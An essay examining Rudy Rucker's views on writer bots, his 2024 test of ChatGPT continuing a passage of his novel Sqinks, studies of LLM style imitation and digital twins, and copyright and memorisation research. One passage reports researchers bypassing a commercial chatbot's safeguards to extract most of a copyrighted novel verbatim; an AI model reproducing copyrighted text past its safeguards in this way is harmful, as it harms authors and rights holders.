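Rucker proposed learning from whatever text a person happens to leave behind. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four LLMs people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not steadily improve the results. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and the researchers supplied the posts in the prompt without training on them, so the study does not rule out Rucker's proposal.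 Still, a large amount of someone's writing may reveal less about them than he assumed.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a trial of a working lifebox. The system imitates one of the paper's authors by retrieving from ten years of that author's messages, with no fine-tuning. Friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden partners and had to pick the real author. They picked the system over a friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the system in 13 of 20.

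Neither result differs reliably from chance, and 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate between about 43% and 82%. The game also gives the players a topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what someone gave you for your birthday, which are the kind grandchildren would ask.

Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an experiment with a decade of private messages, in which fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style and retrieval was better at personal opinions and preferences. The imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew the target. If the difference between fine-tuning and retrieval holds generally, a good lifebox would need training for the voice and a searchable store for the contents, which is much more than a front end.

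### The test of 17 January

Two of Rucker's former colleagues at San Jose State, Jon Pearce and Michael Beeson, urged him to try ChatGPT. He gave about 500 words of a novel in progress to what he calls ChatGPT 4.0, with the instruction "Extend this passage in the style of Rudy Rucker."

Oliver, who is old and rather deaf, narrates the passage. He and Carol, whom Rucker modelled partly on Sylvia, are escaping from the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art through the rain on two flying creatures called skinks, which have just eaten a lot of Andy Warhol paintings. Carol wants to go back and replace the paintings. She says the skinks can grow new ones, and that the ones they ate are "like Flybuzz prompts". Oliver hasn't followed any of this, and the passage ends with him saying "What?"

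In run one, the joke continues and Carol calls him hopeless. Back at their base, the Box Farm, the skinks regurgitate some Warhols, and Carol uses a gadget called the Artmover 3000 to open a "temporal fold" to the museum. They hang the pictures. The Aesthernauts, floating curators from the future, arrive to complain about a disturbance in "the art continuum", but they accept Carol's assurance that she means no harm and leave. Then the Warhols come alive and turn into doorways to other worlds.

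In the second run, Oliver and Carol land on a roof at the Box Farm, and copies of the Warhols appear on the skinks' scales. Oliver suggests returning them in secret, "like art ninjas". Jenna, one of the skinks, nudges open a museum window, and the skinks shed their scales. The couple hang the scales on the wall and leave at sunrise.

Rucker called the two continuations "utterly distinct". Their gadgets and visitors differ, but they share a plot that he supplied. In both, the characters carry out the plan that Carol announces in his passage. In run two, Carol works out that the skinks might be able to reproduce the paintings, which she has already said in Rucker's text. The runs also share vocabulary. "Surreal" appears nine times across the two runs and never in Rucker's passage, and both runs include a kaleidoscope and something rain-soaked.

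Some of the phrases are inventive, such as "Aesthernauts", which combines aesthete, ether and astronaut. In run two, Carol looks down at the city and says it's like a circuit board, "and we're the rogue electrons", which at least gives the reader something to see. But "a quirky adventure in the rain-soaked city of dreams" could be on the back cover of almost any book. Run one also mentions Rucker by name twice, once in "a Rudy Rucker dreamscape", so Oliver seems to be commenting on his own author. Rucker's Oliver never tells the reader how strange everything is. He is pleased that there are no helicopters yet, and he notices that Carol says "Wait!" a lot.

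LLMs often fall back on stock phrasing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs five writing samples from each of more than 400 ordinary authors and asked for new text in the same style. The models imitated news and email more closely than blogs and forum posts, often fell into a generic tone, and gained little from extra samples. Rucker's work is far more likely to be in the training data than those authors' writing, but ChatGPT still gave him the stock phrase "city of dreams".

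Rucker pointed out that ChatGPT had mistaken his skinks for reptiles, though he granted that real skinks are lizards. His are rubbery and segmented, and they can change a rider's clothes in mid-air. *Cyberpunk pioneer Rudy Rucker is back with "Sqinks"* (Frauenfelder, 2025) describes the finished novel as being about AI-like aliens. The novel came out on 15 November 2025 (Agranoff, 2025, *Book Review*), and the new spelling makes readers less likely to think of lizards. Still, the mistake produced the best idea in either run, a skink that grows a Warhol on its skin and sheds it. Only an animal with scales could do this, and it is a neater solution than the Artmover 3000.

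In the most interesting line in the passage, Carol compares the eaten paintings to prompts. This makes the skinks something like an image generator, which takes in other people's pictures and puts out new ones. Neither run develops the idea, and in run two the skinks just make perfect replicas.

Rucker also tried to paste in all 6,000 words he had written so far. The app crashed, but it left the failed conversation labeled "Skinks in Rubber Flight", which he used as the title of his post. ChatGPT had already suggested titles for the novel, including "Warhol's Whimsy" and "Artmover's Dilemma", but he thought none was perfect. He liked the accidental one better because coming from a crash gave it "a meta and transreal significance". ChatGPT labels conversations automatically, though, so the crash probably had little to do with the wording.

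### "Staggered and flabbergasted"

Rucker says that before the test he had thought the hype about ChatGPT was "a bunch of bullshit", which is hard to reconcile with the "big step" he had announced nine days earlier. Afterward he was "staggered and flabbergasted". He found originality and a bit of verve in the writing, but not much humor. Beeson had remarked that choosing the next word by the odds seems a pedestrian method. Rucker supposed that the network's size had put it through a phase transition, an abrupt change like water turning to ice. Testing one model can't show this, because you would have to compare networks of different sizes to see whether the change was abrupt.

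After the second run, Rucker found it "very deflating" that ChatGPT could keep producing new continuations. This variety is easy to produce, however, because the program picks its words partly at random. Rucker would still have to read them all to decide which one the novel needed. He compared the prospect to having a know-it-all roommate who won't shut up, and decided that he wouldn't often use ChatGPT for his fiction. He would go back to "scorning it from afar", which he called the "bitter mockery from the soon-to-be-laid-off craftsman".

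Two runs were enough to refute Rucker's belief that ChatGPT could never write anything colorful. Both continued an unpublished passage, so the model can't have been reproducing a continuation from its training data. They don't show how often it writes this well, or how well it would write a quieter scene. Rucker had warned in December that people can run a prompt several times and post the result they like best. Nothing suggests he did so here, but he knew which text was ChatGPT's and had no human continuation to compare it with. He could easily have copied the Dennett experiment by hiding his own next page among four from ChatGPT and asking his readers to find it.

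In a comment under the post, Rucker said the experiment had made him more conscious of how he writes. He chooses the next bit not only because it fits, but also because it may advance the plot, echo some higher meaning, allude to an event in his life, work out a thought experiment or make a joke. He expected "ChatGPT version 20, say" to do all of this too. He thought people would probably go on writing anyway, "just as we still sing".

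Both runs already advance the plot, and the first brings back Topper and Lady Gray, Oliver and Carol's nicknames from the passage. But even a more capable model couldn't allude to a private memory from Rucker's life, such as one of Sylvia, unless somebody had supplied it, whereas a lifebox would hold such memories.

Rucker had also asked ChatGPT to answer some questions as if it were him. It replied, "I am not Rudy Rucker", and offered to direct him to things he had written on the subject, which is roughly what his own search page does. He supposed that the designers didn't want it to imitate people too readily. This is plausible. It had just imitated his prose, so the refusal probably came from OpenAI's training or instructions rather than a lack of ability. The reader who had suggested training a model on Rucker's work added that Laurie Anderson apparently had a version of ChatGPT trained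 on Lou Reed's writing. She liked talking with it, and her friends thought it was "super creepy".

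## Rucker's views on writer bots in 2025 and 2026

At the end of his January 2024 test, Rucker wrote that he might still get the better of ChatGPT with "some meta parodistic SF trope". He had a chance to try this in the novel he had used for the test, which he published as *Sqinks* in November 2025. By then, its rubbery animals had become aliens that partly resemble LLMs.

He had first planned an alien invasion. In *Invading Aliens?* (Rucker, 2024), posted that April, he called invasions played out and asked Stephen Wolfram what else aliens might want from us. Wolfram suggested anthropology, and the chance to "leverage someone else's irreducible computation". An irreducible computation has no shortcut, so an alien could save a lot of time by finding someone who has already run it. Rucker objected that studying human thoughts wouldn't help an alien predict its own. Wolfram replied that he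 meant the whole structure of knowledge, language and culture more than any single mind. An LLM gets much the same structure from its training data.

Rucker then turned the invaders into exchange students. Each sqink would live with a human, who would later live with the sqinks. He realised he already had such a guest in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which had appeared on his Windows toolbar. It was mining his data while helping him with what it had mined from everyone else. In his sketch of the scene, someone shrieks at finding a sqink in the house, and the sqink answers, "Don't worry, I'm your new assistant." Its advice is probably good, at least until its nastier motives emerge.

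The aliens keep those motives in the finished book. In *Sqinks Novel & Sqinks Journal*, Rucker says they are in some ways "like our new AIs" and seem interested in replacing human brains. Agranoff compares them to tribbles, the fast-breeding furballs of *Star Trek*, and says they feed on creative energy. He reads them as a metaphor for LLMs and what they do to artists. In a joke about authorship, the narrator is an old science fiction writer who is writing *Sqinks* as he lives it, and characters who know they are in his novel sometimes prompt him, as people prompt an LLM, to change the story.

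Rucker and Sterling (2026) describe a similar bargain in *Bottle Imps*. Two aliens grant wishes because they want to see people's deepest desires, and they also offer "extended membership plans".

Between the test and the summer of 2026, Rucker mentions AI on his blog mostly in passing, among photographs, paintings and travels. In *Spring Eases In* (Rucker, 2025), for example, he describes fixing the links in his online *Complete Stories*, which had been jumping to the wrong places for about five years. He used a script that ChatGPT had written and a stranger had posted on Reddit.

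### Giving up on evolution

In June 2026 David Gill of the Point Reyes Reality Investigation Center interviewed Rucker, who had just turned eighty. In the expanded transcript, *New AI * Writer Bots * What is Reality?*, Rucker gives up his view, held since *Software*, that AI would have to evolve. He says simulated evolution takes too long, because real evolution has a whole planet to run on. It also requires a programmer to know what to evolve. At Autodesk he had written a program that adjusted a few behaviour settings so that virtual ants would evolve to get better at eating each other. They didn't evolve very well, and he was never sure he had given them enough settings. A neural network avoids this problem by using an enormous number of simple, all-purpose parts, which can be trained by guessing the next word.

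This is a better account than the "simulated evolution" of his 2024 post, and the point about the ants is a good one. But evolution would be slow even without a planet to simulate. Suppose a network has a trillion weights, and a programmer wants to know which way to move each one. Nudging them one at a time would take a trillion extra runs. A method called backpropagation works backwards from the penalty using the chain rule of calculus, and finds the slope for every weight at roughly the cost of two more runs. The training program then changes each weight w by the rule

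w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the penalty and η is a small step size. This is gradient descent. Evolution learns only how well each whole candidate did, which is very little information for adjusting a trillion numbers.

Rucker still calls the training "unsupervised", and says that it would take people a trillion years to mark all the network's answers. The word fits the first stage of training, but people did judge ChatGPT's answers in a later one. They could finish because a second network learned to predict their judgments. When people prefer answer A to answer B, developers train this network to score A higher, with the penalty

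−log σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and r is an answer's score. The penalty is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when A leads by two points. The chatbot then trains against the scores, with no person in the room.

Much of the feedback for newer models comes from programs that check mathematical answers or run code. The model makes several attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method has more in common with Rucker's ants than next-word training does, although it still uses calculus to adjust the model. It helps less with fiction, because nobody has a program that can check whether a chapter is good.

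### "I'm still the king"

When Rucker told Gill about the 2024 test, he remembered it somewhat differently. He described the prompt as the first half of Chapter Three, though it had been about 500 words. He mentioned only one continuation, although what had crushed him at the time was that ChatGPT could keep writing different ones all day. He also remembered the writing as better. In 2024 he had thought it wasn't bad, with "a bit of verve" and not much humour, but in 2026 he called it "a damn good section" with nature descriptions exactly like his own. He was nevertheless more confident about his own position. In 2024 he had felt like a craftsman about to be laid off, and now he said, "I'm still the king."

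Rucker told Gill, "The writer bots may get there, but they're not there yet." He was judging the bots of June 2026, but the only evidence he gave was a test from January 2024. He also doubted that today's bots could write convincing transrealism, and added, "not that I've tried".

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tried something similar in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had graduate-trained creative writers and three chatbots write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of fifty award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. When the chatbots worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages for both style and quality, while ordinary readers had mixed preferences.

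The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, and the experts switched to preferring the machine's writing. The odds ratios in its favour were 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style and 1.87 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that made the prompted versions recognisable as machine-written. The fine-tuning and writing together cost a median of $81 per author.

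Rucker used a prompt in his test, so his verdict that the result was good but not good enough agrees with the first half of the study. The second half should worry him more, because he has put nearly all of his books online, and anyone could collect them and fine-tune a model on them. But the study's human writers were imitators too, so a fine-tuned model might write more like Rucker than a talented graduate student does and still not write as well as Rucker. Passages of 450 words also don't show whether a machine can sustain a story for the length of a novel like *Sqinks*.

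### Learning and copying

Rucker put his books online because he wants people to read them. He thinks people who like a free copy might buy a proper one, since a novel is awkward to read as a web page or a PDF. He also wanted bots to imitate him, because that would mean "more Rudy books", which he called "a good thing".

Rucker's position makes sense for a writer who has little income from publishers to lose and would gain a lot from being remembered. At the ArmadilloCon convention in September 2026, he said that he had essentially no chance of selling a novel to a big publisher any more, and that he might raise close to $15,000 for each new book on Kickstarter. A month after *Sqinks* came out, he wrote in *Wondering* (Rucker, 2025) that it wasn't selling particularly well. A mid-career novelist who lives on royalties might reasonably feel differently.

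Rucker gets impatient with writers who think chatbots cut and paste. He says the bots read books and learn to imitate them, as would-be authors do, and "it's not a crime". He is right that an LLM has no step in which it pastes in a stored passage. But next-word training rewards memorising as well as learning. The penalty on a book is zero if the model gives each next word a probability of 1, so a model that could recite the book perfectly would get the best possible score on it.

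Some models come close to this with famous books. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*, though not most of the books they tested. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word. They recovered only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

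Bots are probably less likely to copy passages from Rucker's novels than from Harry Potter, because far fewer copies and quotations of his novels are online. The result of his own test also looks like imitation rather than copying. But he presents the test as proof of how the bots work in general, and the same kind of network can both imitate and copy.

Rucker told Gill that the big suit against Anthropic was about the company using pirated copies of books instead of buying them, which he called "low, and stupid, and dumb". He said Anthropic owed money for that, but that emulating the books "remains completely legal". His description of the suit is fair. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, the exception in American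 copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

"Completely" goes too far, though, because one of those judges, Vince Chhabria, warned that such copying will often be illegal. He was mainly worried that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones. Rucker looks forward to this and expects "tons and tons" of scintillating Rudy Rucker novels in the year 3000, when his copyrights will have expired. Chhabria was thinking of authors who still need to sell books, and the fine-tuning study suggests that some of the competing books could be good.

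Rucker also says that writers who post their work are safe if they include a copyright notice. American law protects a work with or without a notice, and a notice won't stop a scraper. A notice also wouldn't have entitled anyone to a share of the Anthropic settlement, which covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office.

### Who should worry

In the interview, Rucker grades prose from one to ten by "heat", his new word for temperature. He gives political speeches and news stories about a one, and boilerplate scripts or fiction perhaps a two. He says writers of low-heat material are already losing work and won't last much longer, while people with their own style and plenty of ideas are safe, "at least for now". "The Reaper" may eventually come for him and Gill too, he says, once lifeboxes of them are good enough to generate their jokes.

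Rucker may have the order wrong. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the award-winning authors had styles of their own, and the fine-tuned model did best on style. Ideas may protect a writer for longer than style does. Rucker's remark about scripts also suggests that a writer can lose a job to a bot that writes worse, because if the producers are "morons", he says, they don't see anything wrong with what the machine gives them.

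### The argument from the body

Gill asked what a bot would need besides a good imitation of Rucker's writing. Rucker said it would need the experiences of his entire life, a living physical body and emotional experiences. He had made a similar argument in 2023, and he mentioned the body again at ArmadilloCon. He tends not to separate his memories, his feelings and some speculative physics, which need different kinds of evidence.

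*Sqinks* shows how Rucker uses his own life. In January 2024 the character Carol was partly based on his late wife, Sylvia. Early that year he began spending time with Barb Ash, a photographer he had met in a Los Gatos coffee shop, as he recalls in a post collected with *Embry's Death. The World Spins On* (Rucker, 2024). By September 2025 Carol was "pretty much" Barb. However well ChatGPT wrote, it could not have drawn on Barb for the character in January 2024.

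But Rucker concedes that much of his past could go into a lifebox, and that getting a bot to refer to it would be "fairly easily done". The bot would still lack whatever he hasn't written down and whatever happens to him next. Someone could test how much this matters by giving one bot his published books and another the same books plus his private journal up to yesterday. People who know him could then compare both bots' work with his own next scene.

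He also argues that ordinary life is too rich for anyone to need clichés. A tree with a hundred leaves, each in one of ten positions, can look 10^100 different ways. Avoiding clichés is good advice for a writer, but this variety gives people no advantage over machines. A string of 25 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 also has 10^100 possibilities, and nearly all of them are worthless, so a writer still has to find the good ones.

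Feeling is harder to test. At ArmadilloCon Rucker said that people are "not just lifebox data patterns" but physical bodies, and that falling in love may depend on whether molecules from one person fit the receptors in another person's nose. Biologists have not conclusively identified a human pheromone, though people do react to how others smell. Whether or not he is right about smell, his example is about falling in love, and a reader gets only the words. Blind comparisons can show whether a machine's love scene moves people but not whether the machine feels anything, so Rucker could still be right that something is missing even if the machine won every comparison.

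In Rucker's fiction, the lack of a body is an engineering problem. A juicy ghost can live in a clone, a dog or even a plant, so if a writer bot needs a body, he has already imagined ways to supply one.

The physics is the weakest part. Rucker suggests that a "quantum field aura" may glow from the brain, and that entanglement, a link between separated physical systems, might carry thoughts between people. Measurements on entangled particles do match in ways that classical physics can't explain, but entanglement alone can't send a message, because acting on one particle doesn't change the odds of any result at the other. Experimenters could test for telepathy by putting two people in separate, shielded rooms, but a positive result wouldn't show that entanglement was the cause.

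Rucker told Gill that the mind lives in Hilbert space, the mathematical space physicists use to describe the possible states of a quantum system. Computer chips have quantum states too, so this doesn't distinguish people from machines. Rucker seems to know he is using the physics loosely. He calls Hilbert space a buzzword that "adds some class" to his science fiction, and at ArmadilloCon he said of entanglement, "Not that I really know what I'm talking about."

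### Filmifying

Rucker has waited decades for Hollywood to film one of his novels. In June 2026 he told Gill that in forty years anyone would be able to turn any book into a full-length movie by pressing a key, in immersive 3D if they liked. By September his estimate was sixty years, "or maybe sooner", and he called the process "Filmifying". He said the novel would become like sheet music that someone plays. The AI could keep the plot or tweak it, and doing the conversion well might become a craft of its own, like writing prompts. He thinks many people will end up "reading" books this way because they read less than they used to.

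Forty years seems a cautious estimate, and sixty even more so. Video generators already make short, realistic clips, and the main difficulties are making them longer and keeping characters and places consistent from scene to scene. Six weeks after the September post, Rucker put "The Bottle Imps" on his blog. Above the story is a picture of the heroes meeting the imp, with a link to Bruce Sterling's AI animation of it.
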